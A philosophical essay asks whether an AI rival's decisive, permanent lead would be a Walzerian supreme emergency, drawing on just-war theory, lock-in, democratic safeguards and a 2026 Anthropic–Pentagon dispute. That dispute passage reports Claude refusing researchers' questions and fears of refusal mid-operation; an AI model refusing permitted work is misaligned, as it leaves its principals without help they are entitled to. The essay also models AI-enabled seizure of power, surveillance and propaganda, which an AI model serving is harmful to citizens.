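Even if AI could make a regime permanent, and a rival's lead would give the rival the opportunity to do this, it would not follow that the lead is a supreme emergency. The argument also depends on the moral premise that permanent rule is grave enough to justify acts that would otherwise be wrong, and better forecasts of AI cannot settle whether that premise is true.

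### Can the enslaved always hope?

Primoratz comes closest to answering this question, although he was writing about war, not AI. Of the four dangers he finds in Walzer's work, he keeps only those involving the extermination or enslavement of whole peoples, then excludes enslavement too. One reason is that any form of slavery, however appalling, is better than extermination. The other is that extermination is irreversible, whereas the enslaved "can always hope to be set free".

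The permanence claim contradicts the second reason. Slaves have escaped, bought their freedom, rebelled successfully in Haiti, and been freed by foreign armies or their own governments. A dictator with an obedient robot army and no foreign enemies could prevent all of these. His subjects might still hope for freedom, but they would have no good reason to expect it for themselves or their descendants.

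This doesn't affect Primoratz's first reason. He treats extermination as a separate category because of both its "enormity and finality", and permanence accounts only for the finality. Someone could answer that slavery is better than extermination mainly because it might end, which is roughly why Russell preferred communist rule to extermination. If the slavery could never end, the two would be much closer, though many people would presumably still rather live under a permanent tyranny than die with everyone they know.

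Primoratz also does not apply finality very strictly. He counts ethnic cleansing, the violent removal of a people from its land, as a second kind of moral disaster. But expelled peoples sometimes return. Stalin deported the Chechens to Central Asia in 1944, and many went home after his death. If ethnic cleansing can be final enough despite such cases, so could a tyranny that was very unlikely to collapse. That is close to how Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in.

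### The survival of a way of life

Primoratz includes ethnic cleansing because of an idea in Walzer's later essay "Emergency Ethics". Walzer, following Edmund Burke, describes a political community as a partnership between the living, the dead and people not yet born. A community can survive losing territory, prestige or its form of government, but Walzer thinks we can imagine no greater loss than that of its "ongoingness", except the destruction of humanity. Primoratz agrees and adds that people driven from their homeland lose the place where they kept up their institutions and traditions, so their community may end even if most of them survive.

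Value lock-in could have a similar effect without relocating anyone. Amodei fears that personal AI agents could shape people's opinions throughout their lives. If the CCP could do this in a defeated democracy, the grandchildren of its citizens might not want the old way of life back, or even know much about it. Power lock-in alone would not necessarily do this. The Poles had no fully independent state between 1795 and 1918, but they kept their language, their religion and their wish for independence.

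Primoratz finds the idea of a threat to morality itself unintelligible, because both prisoners and guards continued to think morally even in Nazi and Soviet camps. Value lock-in might give the idea some sense, since an AI that could change people's opinions might stop them from thinking morally at all. But morality would probably survive even this, because people would still argue about right and wrong. They would keep reaching the conclusions the regime wanted, which is a terrible prospect.

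Walzer's definition of a supreme emergency requires a threat to both values and survival. In "Emergency Ethics", as quoted in a review in *Dissent*, he writes that such an emergency arises when "our deepest values and our collective survival are in imminent danger". He describes the loss of a community as "moral as well as physical extinction". *Situational Awareness* warns that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", which could mean the survival of its people or only of its independence.

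The philosopher Henry Shue separates these two dangers. According to *‘Supreme Emergencies’, ontological holism, and rights to communal membership*, he accepts that a "physical" emergency, in which an enemy would exterminate or enslave a people, might be a supreme emergency. He does not accept that a "political" emergency, in which the people would lose their independence, might be one. Most of the ways of winning that Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe, such as threatening foreign leaders or dictating terms to them, would produce a political emergency. Permanence would make that emergency much worse, but it would not make it a physical one.

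Shue disagrees with Primoratz about enslavement, so on his view a regime that enslaved people could qualify without being permanent. He also thinks the Nazi threat was still severe even though civilisation might conceivably have recovered from a Nazi victory. This seems right, since British leaders in 1940 did not need to believe that Nazi rule would last forever to think it would be unbearable. A harm can therefore be grave enough without being permanent, and the remaining question is whether permanence can make up for a harm being less grave in other respects.

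### Fifty years or a million

Most obviously, permanence makes a harm last longer. Suppose one tyranny is certain and would last 50 years, while another has a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening and would last a million years. Multiplying length by probability gives 50 expected years for each. If every year of tyranny is equally bad and only the expected total matters, the two prospects are equally bad.

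That conclusion would justify far too much. A government could impose a 50-year dictatorship on its own citizens to reduce the chance of a million-year tyranny by 1 in 10,000. It would have caused 50 years of tyranny and prevented an expected 100, so it could claim to have done the right thing. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so nobody could show that the government was wrong. By the same reasoning, if the tyranny might last a trillion years, a 1-in-20-billion chance of it would be as bad as a certain 50 years.

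Counting lives instead of years has the same effect on threshold deontology. Suppose a regime would murder 100,000 people a year for a million years, or 100 billion in all. Someone who would torture an innocent man to save a thousand lives, and who counted expected deaths in full, would also have to torture him to reduce the chance of that regime by 1 in 100 million. Almost any story about the distant future could then override her rule against torture, however strict she might think it was.

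Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the far future has this kind of importance for some decisions. They mainly discuss how to spend money and choose a career, not whether to fight a war. They estimate that there could be 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity lasts on Earth about as long as a typical mammal species, and 10³⁶ if biological humans settle the Milky Way. Even a 0.01 per cent chance of the second outcome adds 10³² to the expected number of lives. The largest future anyone takes at all seriously therefore dominates the calculation, just as the longest possible tyranny dominates the comparison of 50 years with a million.

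It does not follow that anyone may break moral rules for the sake of the far future. Greaves and MacAskill use a principle about high stakes, which *In defense of stakes sensitivity* quotes, to move from what would be best to what people ought to do. Under this principle, when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose an option close to the best available, as long as it breaks no serious "side-constraint" and requires only minor sacrifices of their "personal prerogatives". Side-constraints are rules such as the ban on killing innocent people, and personal prerogatives are permissions to give special weight to one's own life and interests. The principle does not support the emergency argument, because that argument concerns cases where a serious side-constraint applies.

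An earlier version of the principle had no such condition. Mogensen describes it in *Staking Our Future* as the claim that high stakes tend to make constraints and prerogatives insignificant, and thinks there are strong grounds for rejecting it. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* defends the newer version as extremely modest, since moderate deontologists already allow high stakes to override even the most serious constraints. But moderate deontologists can allow this for a likely disaster without also allowing it for one with a 1-in-100-million chance of happening. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their treatment of very small probabilities is controversial and may be essential to their argument.

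Duration still matters, because the chance of permanent tyranny may not be tiny. Clare put it at about 0.3 per cent. If such a regime lasted a million years, that would mean 3,000 expected years of tyranny, and people sensibly insure their houses against less likely events. A defender of the emergency argument could disregard any danger with a probability below, say, 1 per cent, and take duration into account above that threshold. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but Walzer's requirement that a danger be present and real already has a similar effect. The government would also have to consider how much its emergency measures reduced the risk, which might be much less than 1 per cent.

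### Who suffers the extra years

Multiplying years by probabilities assumes that we can add up harms to different people. Many philosophers deny this, at least in some cases. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) gives the example of Lisa, who has a million dollars to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments in at least a million people over hundreds of years. On a fully aggregative view, enough minor ailments would outweigh the death, while a non-aggregative view implies that Lisa should help whoever faces the worst harm, however many people face smaller ones.

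Many philosophers prefer a partially aggregative view, on which we can add up harms only if each is similar enough in seriousness to the harm we are weighing them against. Ten severe disabilities might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could.

On such a view, how much a regime's duration matters depends on how it treats people. A regime that tortured and murdered its subjects would do as much harm to each victim in its 900,000th year as in its first. We could add up those harms and compare them with the harm that emergency measures would do to people alive today. But suppose the regime only stopped people from voting in meaningful elections or building certain kinds of AI. Those losses are real, but much less serious than death. If the emergency measures would kill people, even a million years of mild rule could not outweigh the deaths.

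Suppose we compare individuals' claims, weighting each by how likely that person is to suffer. Someone certain to live under a tyranny then has a claim 20,000 times as strong as someone who faces a 1-in-20,000 chance of the same treatment. If we cannot add up the claims of people in different centuries, a 1-in-20,000 chance of a million-year tyranny is less bad than a certain 50-year one, even though the expected length is the same.

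Mogensen also discusses the non-identity problem. A major political event changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries of tyranny, probably no one alive would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, it is hard to say that the tyranny made them worse off. This does not excuse a brutal regime, because a slave owner wrongs a child born into slavery even if the child would never have existed without slavery. The non-identity problem matters more under mild rule. People in the year 5000 who had good lives and suffered no serious abuse might have little to complain about except having no say in how the world was run.

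### What finality adds

Finality is different from duration. Imagine two equally brutal tyrannies that both last a thousand years, but only in the first do the subjects always have some chance of overthrowing the government. The second seems worse, because people are better off when they can resist and can reasonably hope that their children will be free. But the difference seems much smaller than the difference between a tyranny that lasts a year and one that lasts a thousand.

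Even a short tyranny is final for the people it kills. Someone who died in a Soviet camp in 1940 gained nothing from the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. But every murder is final in this way, and almost nobody thinks a single murder would justify bombing a city. So the special harm of permanent rule must be what it does to a people over many generations.

Some philosophers doubt that the end of a community is necessarily a catastrophe. Communities and ways of life disappear for many reasons. Newfoundland had been a self-governing dominion, but it gave up self-government in 1934 and became a Canadian province in 1949, after a close referendum. It will probably never be a separate country again, but this was not a moral disaster. Valuing communities so highly might also have the terrible implication that a small community is entitled to save itself by killing a much larger number of people,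 as long as the deaths are spread so widely that no other community ends.

Walzer's defenders can reply that communities matter because of what they do for their members, which is how *‘Supreme Emergencies’, ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* interprets him. Each community forms a moral world that shapes its members' identities, so they have a very strong interest in belonging to a community that governs itself. This explains why Newfoundland's case was different, since its people voted to join another democracy and could help govern it. It also explains why a small community should not simply outweigh the lives of everyone else.

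When a community ends, others usually survive. Refugees from Nazi Germany could take their books, beliefs and habits to New York or London, and Germans who stayed could later learn from countries that had remained democratic. Under global lock-in, there would be nowhere else to go and no independent country to learn from. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron (2020) considers whether the danger in Walzer's doctrine is the extinction of a society or of a whole civilisation. Permanent rule over one country would threaten a society, but extending that rule to everyone could threaten a civilisation if it prevented people from living in any other way.

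This is the most convincing reason to treat permanence as important in its own right. It applies only to a regime with global reach, and it is much weaker if that regime lets other countries keep their own laws and customs.

### The option to change course

The argument from moral error gives even a regime's supporters a reason not to make it permanent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained this kind of reason with the example of developing a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. Suppose development is worth 20, while preserving the land will turn out to be worth either 0 or 30, with equal probability. If the government must decide now, development looks better, because preservation has an expected value of only 15.

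But suppose the government will soon find out what the land is worth. It can wait, then develop the land if preservation turns out to be worth nothing and preserve it otherwise. Ignoring the cost of the delay, waiting is worth 25, the average of 20 and 30. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 5 more than developing immediately. Economists call this difference option value, or sometimes quasi-option value.

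Lock-in could destroy a lot of option value, since people might have millions of years to learn. But the amount depends on how likely they are to change their minds. If everyone already knows that a regime is monstrous, they have little left to learn about whether to keep it. It is terrible because people have to live under it. Option value matters most when a regime looks fairly good and its faults are still unknown, as with the New Zealand of 1900. Option value is therefore a good argument against letting any country lock in its values, but it does little to explain why a particularly bad rival's lead would be an emergency.

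The harm of permanence also depends on whether a society would use the power to correct its mistakes. A society with free debate could lose a great deal by giving up that power, but one that refused ever to discuss its mistakes would lose little.

Arrow and Fisher's argument for more caution about irreversible decisions also applies to emergency measures. A government can end export controls if they turn out to be a mistake, but it may not be able to regain control of a misaligned AI it built too quickly, or undo a war that began when it sabotaged a rival's datacentre. A government that wanted to keep its options open would have to count those risks along with the risk of losing to its rival.

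### An earlier last chance

Permanence also brings forward the last chance to act. Suppose a rival could gain an irreversible advantage in five years but would not begin to rule harshly for another 25. To prevent that harsh rule, other countries would have to act within the first five years, before seeing how the rival used its advantage.

An earlier deadline makes the danger more urgent but no more serious. Missing the last ferry of the day is not an emergency for someone who has no particular need to cross. If what the rival would do is bad enough for a supreme emergency, the deadline can make extraordinary measures necessary sooner, but it cannot justify them otherwise.

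Acting sooner also means acting on weaker evidence. In the example, the government would have to predict in year five what its rival's leaders will do in year 30. Walzer accepts that leaders in a supreme emergency cannot be certain, and thinks they may "wager" the definite crime of killing civilians against an "immeasurable evil". This reasoning would be especially tempting if the evil might last forever, because almost any crime would look small by comparison.

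Primoratz thinks Walzer pays too little attention to how grave the crime itself is. Even in a desperate situation, he would allow leaders to kill civilians only if they had very strong reasons to believe that it would work and that nothing else would. Milder measures such as secrecy presumably require less proof, but a government relying on a forecast 25 years ahead could hardly meet his standard for killing anyone.

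A government that broke the rules to stop a rival's AI lead could not easily plead fear as an excuse. The philosopher Brian Orend argues that attacking civilians in a supreme emergency is still wrong but that we may be able to excuse it, as we might excuse someone who uses a bystander as a shield in a moment of terror. Primoratz replies that governments usually make such decisions in committees, with time to consider the alternatives, as the British government did when it decided to bomb German cities. A government would find it even harder to claim blind terror about a danger that was several years away and that its officials had learned about from forecasts.

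The last chance to act might also seem imminent to a government for years on end. Shue (2004), in *Liberalism*, criticises Walzer's description of the nuclear age as a time when supreme emergency "has become a permanent condition". Walzer used this idea to justify nuclear deterrence, despite thinking it wrong to threaten civilians. But he also wrote that supreme emergency is "never a stable position", and that governments are obliged to look for ways out and to take risks to escape. Shue prefers this second view. If two countries could each gain a decisive advantage at any time in the next few decades, they might both feel that they faced an emergency throughout. An exemption that lasted that long would no longer be rare, and Coady thinks its rarity makes it persuasive. The governments would also have even more reason to look for a way out.

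### Permanent but mild rule

The clearest test of whether permanence alone can create an emergency is a regime that is permanent but not very bad in other ways. For example, a victorious China might ban rival AI systems and otherwise leave other countries alone forever.

Permanent but mild rule would be a political emergency on Shue's distinction, so it would not qualify as a supreme emergency. It would not qualify for Primoratz either, since nobody would face extermination or expulsion. Walzer's emphasis on community doesn't seem to change this, because American life would continue in most respects. *Walzer on Community and Emergency* (Sorell, 2013) explains that Walzer does not consider a way of life illegitimate just because it is illiberal, as long as nobody forces it on people. Sorell thinks Walzer is too sympathetic to illiberal ways of life. If he is right, preserving a way of life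 should count for less, and what matters is how the regime treats people. That makes mild rule even harder to describe as a supreme emergency, even if it is permanent.

Mild rule might not stay mild, however. If power were locked in but values were not, the rulers' values could change while their subjects still had no way to remove them from power. Suppose each ruler stays in power for 20 years and has a 1 per cent chance of being murderous. Over a thousand years there would be 50 rulers, and a roughly 40 per cent chance that at least one would be murderous. A country that accepted permanent but mild rule would be taking this risk on behalf of its descendants.

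Value lock-in could reduce the risk if the locked-in values were mild. An AI that reliably enforced a ban on mass murder would protect a regime's subjects from a later ruler who wanted to kill them, so the subjects of a fairly decent regime might want it to lock in some of its values. This complicates the view that power lock-in and value lock-in are two parts of the same danger.

The risk of later atrocities is a good reason to resist even a mild ruler, but the atrocities make the danger grave, and permanence makes them impossible to escape. The same is true of enslavement. Permanence removes one of Primoratz's two reasons for not counting enslavement as a supreme emergency, and could plausibly make a danger that otherwise falls just short qualify as one. It does not seem to do this for the loss of independence alone. On a sliding threshold, permanent but mild domination might still justify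 smaller wrongs, such as stealing secrets or damaging equipment without hurting anyone.

Permanence cannot make up for uncertainty about how the rival would behave, so defenders of the emergency argument have to show that there is a substantial chance of brutal rule and that this rule would extend to other countries. The CCP's abuses inside China do not by themselves show how it would treat other countries.

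## Whether a democracy's victory would be different

Anyone who treats a rival's lead as an emergency has to believe that a victory for their own side would be much better. If their side is a democracy, they have a good reason to believe this, because a democracy can correct its mistakes through elections, free speech and regular changes of leader, and it might keep these institutions and freedoms after winning.

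### Locking in procedures

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few endorsed ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would lock in procedures while leaving people free to change almost everything else. For example, a country might build military AI that always obeyed whichever government had won the last election. Voters could still change taxes, marriage law or foreign policy, but the AI would not obey a president who lost and refused to leave, or a general who tried to seize power.

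An open society may need to lock in some rules to stay open. Voters who can decide anything can elect someone who abolishes elections, and they could not then vote to bring elections back. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that some stability may be necessary to rule out bad values permanently. So a country that wanted to keep its other options open forever would have to give up at least the option of abolishing elections.

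However, honest elections would not be enough. If a government could shape everyone's opinions with the personal AI agents that Amodei fears, it could count every vote correctly and still never lose. The protected procedures would also have to cover the press, public debate and the AI systems that people ask for advice. Somebody would then have to decide what separates persuasion from manipulation. That decision could contain moral errors like any other, and they would last if it became permanent.

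The technology also doesn't determine whose decisions count. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a case in which only certain people's decisions can change an institution's values. Those people could be all the adults in a country, or one family. Engineers who knew how to build an army that always obeyed the winner of an election could presumably build one that always obeyed the current president.

A democracy might start down either path without meaning to. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that AGI could greatly speed up wars and shifts of power, so a single year might bring a great deal of turmoil. Leaders might have to make society more stable to survive, which could begin the kind of gradual lock-in that MacAskill describes. The same steps could lead to a long period of reflection about what to do with the future if everyone took part in the decisions, or to permanent rule by a small group if only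 that group did.

### Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law

Germany already protects some of its procedures from voters. The Weimar constitution of 1919 let parliament change any part of it with a two-thirds majority. In March 1933, with Communist deputies in prison or in hiding and Nazi stormtroopers in the building, parliament used this power to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own, including laws that departed from the constitution.

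West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, was designed to prevent a repeat. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can amend most of it, but Article 79(3) bars any amendment that affects the country's division into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity and human rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state, in which all public authority comes from the people and the government must obey the law.

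This leaves most moral questions open. In 1957 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a law that made sex between men a crime, even though the Basic Law already protected human dignity. Parliament relaxed that law in 1969, repealed the last of it in 1994 and let same-sex couples marry from 2017. Article 79(3) prevented none of these changes. This is good evidence that a constitution can protect people's ability to correct mistakes without locking them in.

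But Article 79(3) does fix some content. Germans cannot, for example, amend the Basic Law to become a centralised state like France. Federalism may make a dictatorship harder to establish, but many countries stay free without it. If a winning democracy chose its own permanent principles, it would probably include some that merely suited its circumstances at the time.

What the protected principles prevent also depends on how judges interpret them. In 1968 parliament amended the Basic Law to let the state tap people's phones without ever telling them, and to let a body chosen by parliament review the taps in place of a court. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1970 that this was compatible with Article 79(3), although three judges disagreed. In 1990 the court struck down a law in Schleswig-Holstein that let some foreign residents vote in local elections, because it took "the people" to mean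 German citizens. Parliament could respond by changing who becomes a citizen, and since 2000 many children of immigrants have been German from birth.

Germany can live with these problems because its constitution is not really eternal. Judges can reinterpret it. Article 146 provides for a new constitution if the German people freely adopt one, though lawyers disagree about whether it could drop the protected principles. As a last resort, people could stop obeying. An AI that enforced the founders' interpretation forever, like the one MacAskill imagines, would prevent all three.

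Who counts as "the people" would matter even more under global lock-in. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so an American election would give the other 96 per cent no say over the country that dominated them. Even an alliance of every democracy would leave out most people, since *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts only 26 per cent of the world's population as living in democracies. Britain still ruled India when it gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, and its elections were much better at correcting mistakes that hurt British people than mistakes that hurt Indians.

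### Three ways for a democracy to win

If the United States won the race, control of the AI could rest with whoever held office under its constitution, with the government in power at the time, or with a small group of officials or company executives. In the first case, control would pass from one government to the next as voters chose, and courts and legislators could restrain whoever had it. In the second, the people in power when the lead became decisive might have won a fair election by 1 per cent of the vote, but they would keep control and nobody could remove them. In the third, the people in control might never have won an election. All three outcomes would be American victories over China, but only the first would preserve the means of correction.

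Amodei supports a democratic coalition, but he also worries that a democracy could use AI to seize power. His January 2026 essay ranks the groups he fears might do so: the CCP, democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies. American law normally stops the government from using its army and intelligence agencies against the population, for example through the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. But so few people are needed to operate AI tools that a government might get around such safeguards, and he thinks some are "already gradually eroding" in some democracies. He compares a democracy armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

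Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He thinks existing law might not do this, because the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. In the past nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but a government could use AI to work out most citizens' loyalties from them. He would support new legislation to prevent such abuses, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

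Autonomous weapons are a harder case, since democracies may need them to defend themselves. Amodei mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. An American president can already order a nuclear attack alone, but other people have to carry out the order. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee autonomous weapons directly.

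Companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or very suspicious. But they control large datacentres and the most capable models, and Amodei warns that they could use their products to brainwash their customers. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can deal with this. He suggests that companies might publicly promise, for example, not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. Such promises would be useful, but a company powerful enough to threaten the state might also get away with breaking them.

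### How American institutions are holding up

Nord and colleagues use data from V-Dem, a project based in Sweden in which experts around the world rate countries' institutions. On its liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone, its score fell by 24 per cent and its rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not class it as a liberal democracy. Hungary took more than four years under Viktor Orbán to decline by as much, and India and Turkey took about a decade.

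The score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, its lowest level in over a century. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. He also dismissed the inspectors general, who investigate misconduct, at 17 or more agencies. The courts' score fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84, though Nord and colleagues say the administration has refused to follow some court orders. A president who wanted to use AI against American citizens would therefore meet less resistance from Congress than earlier presidents would have, and the courts would resist him more than Congress would.

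Election scores have held up, but V-Dem reassesses elections only in the years when they take place. The 2025 figures therefore reflect the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. In March 2026 they expected November's midterms to be decisive. Those midterms will first affect the 2026 index.

Experts who dislike a government may score it too low, so small differences between these scores mean little. But the dismissals and the number of executive orders do not depend on anyone's opinion. Even after the fall in its score, the United States is far more open than China, one of the world's lowest-scoring countries.

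Other democracies have recovered from similar declines. Poland's began in 2015, and voters removed the party responsible in 2023, though the country has not returned to its 2015 score. Brazil recovered after Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election. A court later convicted him of attempting a coup, and the heads of the army and air force testified that they had refused to support his plans.

These recoveries are encouraging for democracies without powerful AI. But Poland's took eight years to begin. If an AI lead became decisive during such a decline, the next election might come too late. Brazil's recovery also depended partly on officers who could refuse, as the soldiers in South Korea could in 2024.

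### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 shows how hard it may be to agree on limits while a government still depends on companies for its AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so that defence contractors would also have to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

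Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the first was an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. The department had not followed the required procedure before acting, but the majority considered this harmless.

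The appeals court did not require evidence that Anthropic had hostile intentions. The Department of War showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation. The majority found this concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

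In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably rehear the case.

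The department has a reasonable argument. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that could change the software an army relied on would have a lot of power over that army. The appeals court thought it significant that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. But if a government can punish suppliers who refuse to help it watch its own citizens, it removes one of the obstacles to watching them. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes also offers little protection where the law has gaps, as Amodei believes it does for surveillance. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in saying this, but his example of recording public conversations does not depend on trusting him.

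The ruling also complicates one precaution against coups, building military AI that refuses illegal orders. Such an AI may sometimes refuse a legal order by mistake, and the court accepted that possible refusals can be a security risk. Congress could decide which orders military AI must refuse and ask an independent body to test the AI. That would be better than leaving the decision to a company or the president.

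The dispute also shows a difference between the United States and China. Anthropic sued its own government and won one of the two cases. In November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and a day later a senior Pentagon official still called it a supply chain risk on television (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). When Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities stopped his company Ant Group from selling shares less than two weeks later, and he largely disappeared from public view for months.

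Voluntary agreements do less to keep companies and governments in check. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor might notice if executives were keeping the best AI for themselves. But the accord is voluntary and deals with how companies run themselves, so it would do little to stop a president from misusing AI. In October, Gizmodo reported, Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Amodei wants oversight by other branches of government, and Clayton's appointment does not provide it because he answers to the president.

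### Would a secure dictator be less cruel?

The difference between a democracy's victory and a rival's also depends on how bad the rival's rule would be. Some people argue that the CCP censors, spies on and imprisons people mainly to stay in power. If AI made its rule completely secure, it would have much less reason to do these things. Harmless critics could say what they liked, and the camps would serve no purpose. Its ruler could also easily afford to be generous. If his economy were 100 times as large as today's world economy, he could give everyone alive the current world average income with 1 per cent of it.

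On this view, competing for power makes people worse, and they may improve once their hold on it is secure. Most people have some sympathy for others, and a ruler with nothing to fear would have time to learn and reflect. Seizing power with AI might also depend more on technical foresight than on ruthlessness, so the winners might be less cruel than past dictators.

There is some historical support for this. The future emperor Augustus and his allies had many of their political opponents killed in 43 BC, when their position was insecure, but he ruled fairly mildly after defeating his rivals. The philosopher Seneca held him up as an example to the young emperor Nero in *On Mercy*, but Nero later ordered Seneca to kill himself.

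Rulers can be cruel out of conviction or sadism as well as fear. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews out of conviction. The Jews posed no threat to Nazi rule, and the killing continued even when German industry was short of workers. Greater security would have made it easier. Safety would not make a sadistic ruler kinder either, and MacAskill and Althaus both worry that such people are especially likely to seek this kind of power. Their ambition might matter less if winning required technical foresight more than ruthlessness, but nobody has yet taken power this way, so there is no evidence about who would succeed.

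A ruler might also never feel safe. By 1937 Stalin had defeated his main rivals in the party, but his police shot nearly 700,000 people in that year and the next. Some historians think he feared traitors in a coming war. A future dictator could fear foreign powers, his own officials or a fault in his AI long after his position looked secure to everyone else.

Security removes a restraint on rulers as well as a motive. Rulers who need workers, taxpayers and soldiers have some reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. Oil-rich states give a rough idea of what happens when rulers need their people less. Qatar's rulers provide their citizens with free healthcare and education, while most people in Equatorial Guinea have remained poor during decades of oil production under the same president. Neither government is entirely secure, but these cases suggest that a ruler's character matters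 more when he depends less on his people.

The CCP's present abuses are weaker evidence of how it would behave after a decisive victory than they first appear, because some of them are responses to insecurity. But this doesn't show that it would be kind. The victor could also be the party, its leader or a small group around him, and these might behave very differently. The same uncertainty applies to anyone who seized power in Washington. In either country, security might make a fairly decent person kinder and a malevolent one worse.

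The more secure a regime is, the more likely it is to last, but the less it needs to frighten people. Someone who predicts a permanent and brutal tyranny therefore needs to explain why the rulers would remain cruel after they had nothing to gain from it. Conviction and malevolence are both plausible explanations, but a list of things the CCP does to stay in power does not establish either.

### What would still be different

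The strongest difference between the two sides is that Americans can still argue openly about these dangers and vote for politicians who want to prevent them. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* adds, though only as an impression, that most moral innovation in recent centuries began in the West and reached China and other authoritarian states later, if at all. Authoritarian governments have sometimes moved first. Soviet Russia legalised sex between men in 1922, decades before Britain or New Zealand. But Stalin made it a crime again in 1934, and nobody could campaign openly against his decision. Free debate does not guarantee progress, but it lets people object when a government reverses it.

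This difference exists now, before anyone has a decisive advantage. It would last afterwards only if the people who controlled the AI had to leave office when they lost an election. That would require military AI that obeyed the law instead of one person, courts and legislators with access to systems good enough to check it, and limits on surveillance and propaganda that a president could not waive. For the difference to last for people in the rest of the world, they would need some way to influence a country in which they could not vote.

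Most of these safeguards do not yet exist. Without them, a democracy's victory would probably still be better than a dictatorship's, because more people would initially be able to expose and resist its leaders. But it might be only a little better, and a president could remove much of that advantage by using an emergency to bypass Congress and the courts.

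## What follows when both sides can claim the emergency

If a permanent Chinese victory would be an emergency for Americans, Chinese leaders could say the same about a permanent American one, and American writers have given them reasons to. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win so clearly that China accepts its terms, and Amodei has hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union broke up. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has long treated that collapse as a warning to his own party.

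### Can an enemy use the doctrine?

Most rules of war apply to both sides. Soldiers may not shoot prisoners whether their country is the aggressor or the victim, and each army has a reason to obey because it wants the other to obey too. Waldron asks whether Walzer's doctrine could also apply to both sides. If it could, and if sincere fear were enough to invoke it, the United States and China might each be entitled to sabotage the other's datacentres.

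The obvious reply is that an emergency depends on the actual threat, not on who feels threatened. A burglar may be terrified of the householder who confronts him, but his fear does not entitle him to shoot her. Similarly, a government that mistook a harmless neighbour for a new Third Reich would not be in a supreme emergency, however frightened it was. The doctrine would then set the same conditions for both sides, but perhaps only one would meet them.

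Walzer gives the exemption only to states fighting a just war, which was another way to tell the two sides apart in his own case. At the end of the Second World War about 12 million Germans fled or lost their homes in Eastern Europe, and Primoratz counts the violent removal of a people as a moral disaster. Germany still could not have claimed the exemption, because its war was unjust. In a peacetime AI race neither side has attacked the other, so each side's claim has to rest entirely on how bad the other's victory would be.

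Because both sides can claim the emergency, it is hard to choose a standard that suits the American case. If losing independence is enough, China can claim an emergency too, because an American victory on Aschenbrenner's terms would leave it permanently unable to build competing AI. If the standard is brutal rule, the American claim is stronger, since the CCP seems more likely than an elected government to rule brutally. But Americans would then have to show that the CCP would treat foreigners brutally, which is one of the hardest parts of their case. Chinese critics could also point out that someone might seize power in Washington.

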